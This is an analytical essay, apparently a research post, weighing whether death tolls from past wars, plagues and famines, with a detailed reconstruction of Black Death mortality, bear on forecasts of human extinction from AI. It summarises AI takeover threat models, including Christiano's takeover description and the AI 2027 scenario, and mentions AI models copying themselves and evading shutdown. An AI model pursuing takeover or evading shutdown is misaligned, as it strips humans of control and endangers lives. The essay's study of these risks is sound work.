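# The largest shares of humanity killed by past catastrophes, and what they imply about the probability of human extinction from AI

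## What is the argument?

Historians know of no war, plague, famine or natural disaster in the written record that killed more than a modest share of the people then alive. Some forecasters and critics infer from this that artificial intelligence (AI) is very unlikely to kill everyone, and that a probability of 10% or more is implausible.

People at the leading AI companies now publicly state probabilities of that size. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. *Here's how AI could kill us all*,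 an Axios round-up from the same month, reports that experts who worry about this mostly fear that people will turn a very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of one.

Set out in steps, the argument against such estimates runs:

1. No event in the written record killed more than some modest share of humanity.
2. Forecasters should judge a disaster caused by AI by that same record.
3. Killing everyone would therefore exceed all precedent many times over.
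4. So a probability of 10% or more needs far stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

### Terms

The *death fraction* of an event is the number of deaths it caused divided by the world population when it began. A famine that kills 80 million people in a world of 8 billion has a death fraction of 1%. Comparing raw death tolls instead would make a medieval plague look small beside a modern war only because fewer people were alive during the plague.

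A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new case is. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt built one from seventeen events that each lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them happened after 1500, which gives a *base rate*, or historical frequency, of about 2% per year. For events that killed at least a tenth of humanity, Steinhardt's figure is 0.2% per year.

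Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the base rate before looking at the details of the case. Steinhardt multiplies an annual rate of 0.2% by 25 to get a 5% chance of a disaster on that scale in the next 25 years, without considering which virus or war would cause it.

The *tail* of a probability distribution is the part that covers the rarest and most severe events. Most wars and famines kill a tiny share of humanity, but the Black Death, the fourteenth-century plague, killed a large enough share to be far out in the tail.

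*Extinction* is the death of every human. The 2022 forecasting tournament also counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction, according to Hadshar's account of its AI forecasts. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, such as one that leaves a few million people who can never rebuild a city. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more loosely, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and some of the estimates in circulation use his definition.

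### How much each premise carries

One can check the claim that no recorded event killed more than a modest share of humanity by counting historical deaths. If it holds, extinction would exceed all precedent. Extinction would be ten times as large as the worst event on record if that event killed a tenth of humanity, or five times as large if it killed a fifth.

Those multiples probably understate the gap. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out that killing 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 800,000, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, a disaster would have to shrink the population by a factor of more than 1.6 million, compared with about 1.1 for a disaster that kills 10%.

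Much of the dispute is about whether AI belongs under the same record, which is a matter of judgment. Steinhardt gives a reason to think it does. People have invented a great many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe in his sense, so the fact that a technology is new cannot by itself move a forecast far above the base rate. But the same essay argues that AI shares features with the things that did cause catastrophes, among them the ability to copy itself. A forecaster can therefore start from the record and still doubt that AI belongs with the harmless inventions.

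The strength of evidence needed to justify a 10% estimate depends on the forecaster's starting probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the record of past catastrophes alone justified a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI over some period, or odds of 1 to 999. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so reaching it would take evidence 111 times more probable if AI is going to kill everyone in that period than if it isn't. If the starting probability were one in a million, the factor would have to be about 111,000.

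Sceptics think no evidence that strong is available. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) grants for the sake of argument that machines might be superintelligent (far more capable than any human) and might want to take over, but complains that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would then kill everyone. Hubinger's worry rests instead on the fact that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Among other things, the two sides disagree about whether that is strong evidence of extinction or only evidence of danger.

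### Three inferences from the same record

People who appeal to history tend to run together three inferences that rest on different evidence and can fail separately.

One argument infers that human extinction is unlikely from the fact that it has never happened. It considers only whether extinction occurred in each period, so its strength depends on the number of periods. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the probability of a first occurrence in the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without one. If the trials are the fifty centuries of writing, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 52, or about 2%. If they are the roughly 3,000 centuries in which *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance is 0.03%. The choice of trial changes the answer by a factor of almost sixty, and in both cases the rule assumes that the next century is like the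 earlier ones, which people who fear AI deny.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, applies the same inference to predictions instead of disasters. After the First World War, prominent people declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that a strategic nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller's evidence is a record of failed predictions, which counts more against the forecasters than against the danger. Mueller also notes that current estimates are harder to discredit than Morgenthau's certainty, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction and is still alive ten years later can claim to have been 90% right.

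A separate argument uses the sizes of past catastrophes to estimate the chance of a much larger one. If the worst disaster in one history killed 0.1% of humanity, and several disasters in another each killed 40%, neither history contains an extinction. Reasoning from "it has never happened" therefore gives the same answer for both, while anyone reasoning from sizes would think extinction much more likely in the second.

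The argument involves fitting a curve to the shares of humanity killed by past catastrophes and extending it to deadlier events. Steinhardt found that, among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. Vasco Grilo fitted curves to deaths in conflicts alone. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that the probability of higher death tolls drops abruptly once a year's conflict deaths pass about 0.1% of the world's population, and concludes that the chance of a conflict causing extinction is "astronomically low". The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of event, but a forecaster would get very different probabilities of extinction from AI depending on which curve they used.

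The remaining step is to infer that humanity is hard to kill off because every past catastrophe left survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer that addresses this objection, describes the reasoning that humans have survived every disaster so far and that even a global nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. Vermeer's team at RAND started from a similar hypothesis, that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, and tried to disprove it. They came to think that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

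This inference concerns only part of the calculation:

P(extinction) = P(disaster) × P(nobody survives, given the disaster)

Someone can think a huge AI disaster is quite likely and still think extinction is very unlikely. If they give the disaster a 20% chance, and give a 1% chance that such a disaster would leave nobody alive, they should give extinction a 0.2% chance. The inference from past catastrophes also depends on why people survived them. Remote villages may have escaped a plague because no infected traveller reached them, and isolation would also protect people from some engineered plagues. It is less clear that it would protect them from an adversary that searches for survivors. In the scenario *AI 2027*, drones kill the people left in bunkers and submarines after the AI releases its biological weapons. Steven Pinker quotes this scenario in order to attack it in *Will We All Go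 Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Three outcomes that share a word

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios notes. A forecast of doom is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which they mean.

The 2022 tournament defined an *AI catastrophe* as an event in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The historical record bears on this outcome fairly directly, because disasters near that size are rare but, by Steinhardt's estimate, have happened. Extinction would be a death fraction of 100%, and no recorded disaster comes close to that, so the record bears on extinction only through extrapolation.

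Humanity could permanently lose control to AI without anyone dying, so past death tolls are not evidence of how likely that is. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined OpenAI's board, described such a takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die. But Christiano counts a takeover as terrible even if everyone lives, because it would end human self-determination. Precedents for a takeover would have to come from conquests and coups. The economist Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, accordingly collects separate benchmarks for human extinction and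 for AI capturing humanity's resources.

Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a 2024 survey asked 1,580 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and over half gave at least 10%. That group would include a researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of an earlier round, in which half the respondents gave 5% or more.

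### Current estimates

Christiano's estimates vary widely with the question, and none of them is a probability of extinction. At the Hinton Lectures he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. Wells adds that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that an AI *able* to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown, which is a claim about capability.

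At the other end, Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), and Marcus tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The lowest figures in the table date from 2022 and come from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability | Reported by |
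|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "doom" | no date | 99.99% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | three years, at full speed | about 50% | Wells |
| Scott Alexander | extinction | no date | 20% to 33% | Pinker |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "catastrophic outcome" | no date | 10% to 25% | Axios |
| Elon Musk | "doom" | no date | about 20% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | "doom" | no date | 10% to 20% | Axios |
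| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% | VandeHei and Allen |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| The same superforecasters | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 | 0.0001% | Hadshar |

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own. Among the high estimates, only Hubinger's and Alexander's are plainly about extinction, and only Hubinger's has a date, so it is the easiest to compare with the historical record. Hubinger's 10% chance, spread evenly over ten years, is a little over 1% per year. That is about five times Steinhardt's base rate for disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, even though Hubinger's estimate is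 for a disaster that kills everyone. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.005% per year, a fortieth of the same base rate.

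## Who makes the argument, and in what form?

Hardly anyone relies only on past death tolls to reject a 10% estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. Vasco Grilo comes closest. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament explicitly used death tolls in their arguments about pandemics, but on AI they mostly gave other reasons, such as the number of things that would have to go wrong first.

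### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on particular risks. About 30 of these experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and that people typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Later, the two kinds of forecaster read each other's arguments and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning.

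Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for distant dates the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted everyone else's forecasts. The people who were best at this also gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small social group who talk a lot about forecasting.

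The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Karger, who worked on the forecasting tournament, reports in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the totals for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Months of discussion did little to close the gaps between the two groups.

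The superforecasters' numbers are low, but they don't look like the numbers of people who think AI belongs with the plagues and wars of the past. One can see this by dividing their median for extinction by their median for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The result is a rough guide to how often they thought such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone. (It is only rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

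| Cause | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinctions per disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |

*Superforecasters' medians for 2100, from Hadshar; the last column is a calculation from them.*

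By this measure, the superforecasters thought an AI disaster was about a hundred times as likely as a natural plague to leave almost nobody alive. They also did not treat a lack of precedent as decisive, since they gave a 9% chance that some event would kill a tenth of humanity within five years by 2100. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that perhaps no recorded event has killed that many people that quickly, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death both took decades.

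### Death tolls in the forecasters' reasoning

Each team wrote down its reasons for its forecasts. The teams used past death tolls most clearly when forecasting whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

Most teams started by counting epidemics of that size. Williams reports that their base rates were usually between 0.1% and 0.5% per year, and most often 0.3% to 0.35%, depending on how far back they looked and which events they included. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.3% per year compounds to about 21% and 0.35% to about 24%. Several teams noted a figure in that range.

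The forecasters then adjusted the base rate up for travel and ageing populations, and down for vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team observed that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that a comparable toll today would require a pathogen new to everyone. The median forecasts ended up below the base rate.

The outside view worked less well for bioweapons. Most forecasters counted only attacks that had succeeded on the scale in question, which usually gave them a base rate of zero. The main exception was the question about states killing at least 1,000 people, where they could count Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. A base rate of zero doesn't justify a forecast of zero, so they had to reason about how hard such a weapon is to make and why anyone would prefer it to bombs. Anyone who forecasts human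 extinction from AI also starts with a base rate of zero and has to reason about how it could happen.

The organisers excluded two other questions about pathogens from the discussions, one on the death of 10% of humanity and one on extinction, because they feared that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas. Instead, they asked only for numerical estimates in a survey. Superforecasters and biorisk experts nearly agreed on the probability that a natural pathogen kills 10% of humanity, at 1% and 0.85%. Their estimates for extinction from any kind of pathogen were 0.012% and 1.01%, a difference of more than 80-fold. Only seven biorisk experts answered, and the extinction figures include engineered pathogens, so I would not give the comparison much weight.

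The pattern is still what we would expect if the historical record constrains forecasts for disasters of familiar sizes but leaves room for disagreement about much larger ones.

In the rationales on AI that Hadshar quotes, teams made little use of past death tolls and mentioned the base rate only in passing. Some members of one team thought the logistics of killing nearly everyone made extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but they gave no rate and listed no events in that passage. Other teams appealed to human adaptability and to the millions of people who live in remote places, which is an inference from past survival. Some cited the poor record of earlier predictions about AI, including Ray Kurzweil's, much as John Mueller cites the poor record of predictions of doom.

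### Which claim is extraordinary?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the case for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lends this suspicion some support, since the AI experts in its survey who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested the idea in April and May 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

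Eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI took part in the study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

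The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A collapse counted if it kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way policymakers were responding to AI. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

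The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between their estimates shows nothing about forecasters in general. But the gap remained after eight weeks of argument between people who could state each other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for these sceptics' low estimates, though it may explain the views of AI experts elsewhere.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned group both accept the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", but disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group points out that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and so finds it extraordinary to claim that humanity will go on living alongside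 something smarter.

Each side can use the maxim to demand strong evidence for whatever it already finds improbable, so the maxim can't settle the dispute. At the end of the study, the median probability was 20% among the concerned participants (odds of 1 to 4) and 0.12% among the sceptics (odds of about 1 to 832). To move from the sceptical median to the concerned one, a participant would need evidence about 208 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving the other way would take equally strong evidence against the catastrophe. The demand for "far stronger evidence" in the argument from death tolls has force only for someone who already agrees that the record of past disasters sets the starting probability.

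The sceptics did name some evidence that would change their estimates. One example was evaluators concluding by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, against 25% for the median concerned participant. The median sceptic also said such a finding would raise their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe tenfold to 1%, which is still a tenth of Hubinger's estimate.

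The sceptics thought harm short of extinction was much more likely. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable on average (a well-being score below 4 out of 10). The concerned group's median was 40%. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries. Because the 30% covers all three outcomes, it is not the sceptics' probability of extinction. For this century, they gave 7.6% to the three outcomes combined, and only 0.01% to 0.03% to each of the survey's three routes to extinction (misuse by people, an AI that intends it, and an AI that causes it by accident).

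The groups differ more sharply on an intermediate question, whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. So the two groups disagree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster larger than any on record, and not only about whether a few thousand people would survive one.

### Writers who argue from the record

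Grilo argues from the sizes of past disasters, extrapolating a tiny probability of extinction from conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo applies this probability to the future and argues that "extraordinary evidence would be required" to conclude that an AI, biological or nuclear conflict had "a decent chance of causing human extinction". Grilo thinks people reach high estimates largely because they give the outside view too little weight. Grilo responds to the objection that weapons are now far deadlier by arguing that they also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, and that the deaths from those centuries still point to a very low risk.

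This is the simplest form of the argument from death fractions, and its weak point is what counts as a "conflict". The data cover political disputes between organised groups, or between such a group and civilians, that killed at least 32 people in a year. An AI that secretly released a pathogen might never enter a dispute like these, and the data exclude epidemics in general. In a later post on pandemics, Grilo asks whether one could cause extinction and answers "possibly, at least on priors".

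Steinhardt, like Grilo, works from the sizes of past disasters, but this method doesn't have to lead to Grilo's conclusion. Steinhardt writes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that "most competitive forecasters start their forecasts by looking at historical reference classes", and pairs disasters that killed many people with a second reference class, the extinctions of other species.

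The inference from "it has never happened" appears most openly in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study. The commenter was trying to explain why the sceptics seemed to need fewer arguments than their opponents. Nobody has ever built an AI that matches humans across the board, the comment runs, or a technology that could kill everyone, or one that could kill a million people and was also cheap and easy to copy. A sceptic can therefore point to the record, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will differ. Another reader replied that this explains the concerned group's long arguments without excusing them, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right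 and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament analysis later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.)

The commenter's list creates a problem for the sceptic. If nobody has ever built a superintelligent AI, there has been no occasion when one could have killed everyone and didn't, so the past fifty centuries don't count as tests of whether one would.

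Mueller also argues from the fact that doom has never come, using a list of failed prophecies, while Michael Vermeer's project at RAND started from the idea that humans are hard to kill off. In Scientific American, Vermeer mentions forecasts that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0 to 10%, and explains that his team doubted such numbers were much use for policy. His work is therefore an awkward source for anyone who wants to replace 10% with a smaller figure.

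### Low estimates that rest on other grounds

The sceptics in the 2023 study did not include past death tolls among their best arguments. They wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that nobody has shown that AIs will want to harm people. They also expected humans to solve the problem of controlling AI, and thought 2100 was too early for a sufficiently dangerous AI to exist. Rosenberg and colleagues mention historical comparisons from the discussions, including the Industrial Revolution, the Y2K scare and the species that died out after humans arrived, but none to a war or plague.

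The argument from many steps is a large part of the dispute, and three sceptics named it as their main disagreement with the other side. If extinction requires five things to happen, and each has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the total probability is about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' initial median. The concerned group applied the same calculation to survival. If survival requires three things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of failure is 27%, close to that group's initial median. Neither calculation uses evidence from history. The result depends on whether the forecaster treats extinction or survival as the outcome that requires a chain of events.

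Estimates of the risk also depend on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. Among superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Hadshar reports that it rose to 1% assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely arrives by 2070, and to 3% if the deadline for extinction moves to 2200. An early arrival would therefore roughly quadruple their estimate for this century but leave it far below 10%.

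In the 2023 study, the sceptics expected powerful AI about as confidently as the concerned group did. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software.

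Others doubt that an AI would want to kill everyone. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other sceptics would find that high. Past death tolls can't confirm or refute that estimate, because the plagues and famines that caused them had no aims.

Several published critics also make arguments that don't depend on how many people past catastrophes killed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", citing the physical limits such a system would face and dubious assumptions about how intelligence and technology develop. Gary Marcus objects that nobody has properly explained how machines would kill everyone, and his objection would be just as strong if the Black Death had killed half of humanity. Steven Pinker criticizes the particular scenario in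 *AI 2027*, and one could accept his criticism without having any view about the worst plague on record.

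## What share of humanity did the worst events kill?

The Black Death probably killed about a tenth of the people then alive, and no other event of comparable speed in the written record killed a larger share. Published figures for it range from 5% to 44%, though, and a few other disasters have reported death tolls that, if correct, would rival that of the Black Death. Several of these figures look much less believable when compared with the number of people who lived in the places the disaster reached.

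Many of the figures in circulation come from Wikipedia. For *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, Fabiano took its list of natural disasters, divided the highest toll for each by the world population at the time, and then read the specialist literature on the three with the largest shares. Jacob Steinhardt wrote a script to collect wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Steinhardt's published essay, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, concentrates on events that lasted less than a decade, while the working draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, also has tables of longer events.

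The figures for wars and famines in the table below come mostly from Steinhardt. Those for pandemics and the Americas are based on Fabiano and on Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023).

| Event | Duration | Deaths | World population | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 7 years | 45 million | 450 million | 5% | 10% | 44% |
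| Plague of Justinian, first wave, 541–44 | 3 years | 5.6 million | 253 million | – | 2.2% | 24% |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 2 years | 50 million | 1.86 billion | 0.9% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 4 years | 27 million | 7.8 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 199 years | 41 million | 445 million | – | 9.3% | 22% |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–63 | 8 years | 13 million | 282 million | – | 4.6% | 13% |
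| Taiping rebellion, 1850–64 | 14 years | 28 million | 1.28 billion | – | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 4 years | 20 million | 1.82 billion | 1.0% | 1.1% | – |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 6 years | 70 million | 2.27 billion | – | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Great Famine in Europe, 1315–17 | 2 years | 8 million | 454 million | – | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Famines in east-central China, 1907–11 | 4 years | 22 million | 1.72 billion | – | 1.3% | – |
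| Great Chinese Famine, 1959–61 | 2 years | 29 million | 2.97 billion | – | 1.0% | – |
| Shaanxi earthquake, 1556 | one day | under 1 million | 0.5 billion | – | – | 0.18% |
| Floods in China, 1931 | months | up to 4 million | 2 billion | – | – | 0.2% |
| Depopulation of the Americas, 1492–1600 | 108 years | 48 million | 498 million | 5.2% | 9.7% | – |

*A dash marks a missing estimate. Several of the high figures are almost certainly wrong, for reasons explained below.*

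Earthquakes and floods have killed very small shares of humanity. Fabiano lists 0.4% for the earthquake that destroyed Antioch in 526, but that would mean about a million deaths at a time when even Constantinople had only roughly 400,000 inhabitants. The usual estimate of 250,000 deaths is about 0.1% of humanity. Seven of the eight famines in Steinhardt's list of fast disasters each killed between 1.2% and 1.4%.

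### The Black Death, region by region

Our World in Data notes that no comprehensive estimate of the Black Death's global toll exists, so any global figure has to be a sum of regional guesses. Fabiano's sum is:

5.5% (Europe) + 1.5% (Middle East and North Africa) + 3% (China) = 10%

Fabiano starts with Europe, where historians' estimates of the share who died range from a quarter to two-thirds. A third of all Europeans was 5.5% of humanity. One expert estimated that a third of the people in Syria and Egypt died, and extending that rate to the whole Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5% of humanity. There is almost no evidence for China. Fabiano supposes that it lost people at half of Europe's rate, one in six, which adds another 3%.

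Working backwards from these numbers gives the share of humanity that lived in each region, which makes it easy to try other death rates.

| Region | Share of humanity | Fabiano's rates | 39% of Europe dies, China escapes | 60% of Europe dies, China loses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 16.5% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| China | 18% | 3.0% | 0% | 5.4% |
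| Total | 39% | 10% | 7.9% | 16.8% |

The last total is close to 17%, which Fabiano gives as the highest estimate. Fabiano also cites a literature review in which Luke Muehlhauser estimated 5% to 15%. The low end assumes that nobody in Asia died.

Steinhardt's figure for the Black Death is 27.2%, or 122 million deaths in a world of 450 million people. The population is uncontroversial, so the gap comes from the death toll. Steinhardt seems to have taken the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of Wikipedia's lowest and highest tolls, which are 75 and 200 million for the Black Death. The same calculation gives Steinhardt's tolls for Justinian's plague (39 million, from 15 and 100 million) and the 1918 influenza (41 million, from 17 and 100 million).

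That is a poor way to summarise this range, because the top end is less credible than the bottom. Two hundred million deaths would be 44% of humanity, but only about 39% of people lived in Europe, the Middle East, North Africa and China combined. Fabiano calls 44% "nearly impossible".

Even a death toll of 122 million is hard to reach. Suppose the plague killed 50 million people in Europe, about the highest estimate specialists give, and 7 million in the Middle East and North Africa. Another 65 million would have to die elsewhere. China had about 80 million people, so it would have to lose four-fifths of them unless the plague also devastated India or another populous region. Neither Fabiano nor Steinhardt offers evidence that it did. If only a third of Europeans died, deaths in Europe, the Middle East, North Africa and China would total less than 122 million even if the plague had killed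 everyone in China.

Death tolls can also grow as writers copy them from one another. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa et al., 2025) puts the European dead at 80 million, or about 65% of the population, but 80 million is the usual estimate of Europe's entire population at the time.

### How many Europeans died?

Fabiano's figure of one third is low compared with recent estimates. Dattani's *Measuring the Black Death* lists three. The economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama calculated an average death rate of 38.75% for Western Europe from data on more than a hundred cities. The historian John Aberth puts the rate for Europe at 51% to 58%, and the historian Ole Benedictow puts it at more than 60%.

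Nobody at the time counted the dead, so all three rely on records that people kept for other reasons. English dioceses wrote down when a parish got a new priest, and these replacements suggest a death rate between 40% and 73%. But some of the priests who were replaced had run away or resigned. Those who stayed were probably in more danger than their parishioners, because they were older, visited many households and tended to live near stores of grain, which attract rats.

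Tax and rent registers cover more people but mostly list heads of households. In *The Black Death*, Benedictow explains how to correct for this. Suppose half of the householders on a rural register disappear and the average household shrinks from 4.5 people to 4, as it did in the Tuscan countryside. Then 44% of the original population is left, so 56% died. Benedictow adds a few percentage points for the poor, who were often missing from the registers and died at higher rates.

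The correction's weak point is its assumption that households shrank because people in them died. Dattani points out that survivors also moved into houses the plague had emptied. A son who left home to take over a dead neighbour's farm would make his father's household smaller, and the correction would count him as dead.

Benedictow finds similar death rates from Spain to England, and infers that rates were about the same in the rest of Europe. If so, farmers should have abandoned fields all over the continent. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) tests this with pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. When villagers die, less grain is grown, so less cereal pollen settles, and within five to ten years shrubs and young trees start to grow on the empty fields. The paper compares the century before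 the plague with the century after it in 21 regions.

After the plague, farming contracted sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but it continued or expanded in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that the plague had little or no impact in some regions, and that historians can't use one region's losses to predict another's.

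Pollen data can't be converted into a death toll, and these data leave out central and northern England and the Low Countries, where the plague is well studied. They also measure farming rather than population. Settlers in fourteenth-century Poland were clearing new land, so the country could have lost many people and still produced more cereal pollen. I think the study still seriously weakens the highest estimates, because they depend on extending rates from well-documented places to everywhere else. If half of Europeans lived in regions that lost 60% of their people, and the other half in regions that lost 10%, the average would be 35%, which is almost exactly what Fabiano assumes.

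### Did the plague reach China?

Benedictow places the first outbreak of the Black Death in the steppe north-west of the Caspian Sea, in the spring of 1346. Historians used to think the disease began in China, but he argues that it didn't travel along the Silk Road. The Mongols who ruled the steppe had converted to Islam some decades earlier and no longer tolerated Christian traders, which cut the caravan routes between China and Europe.

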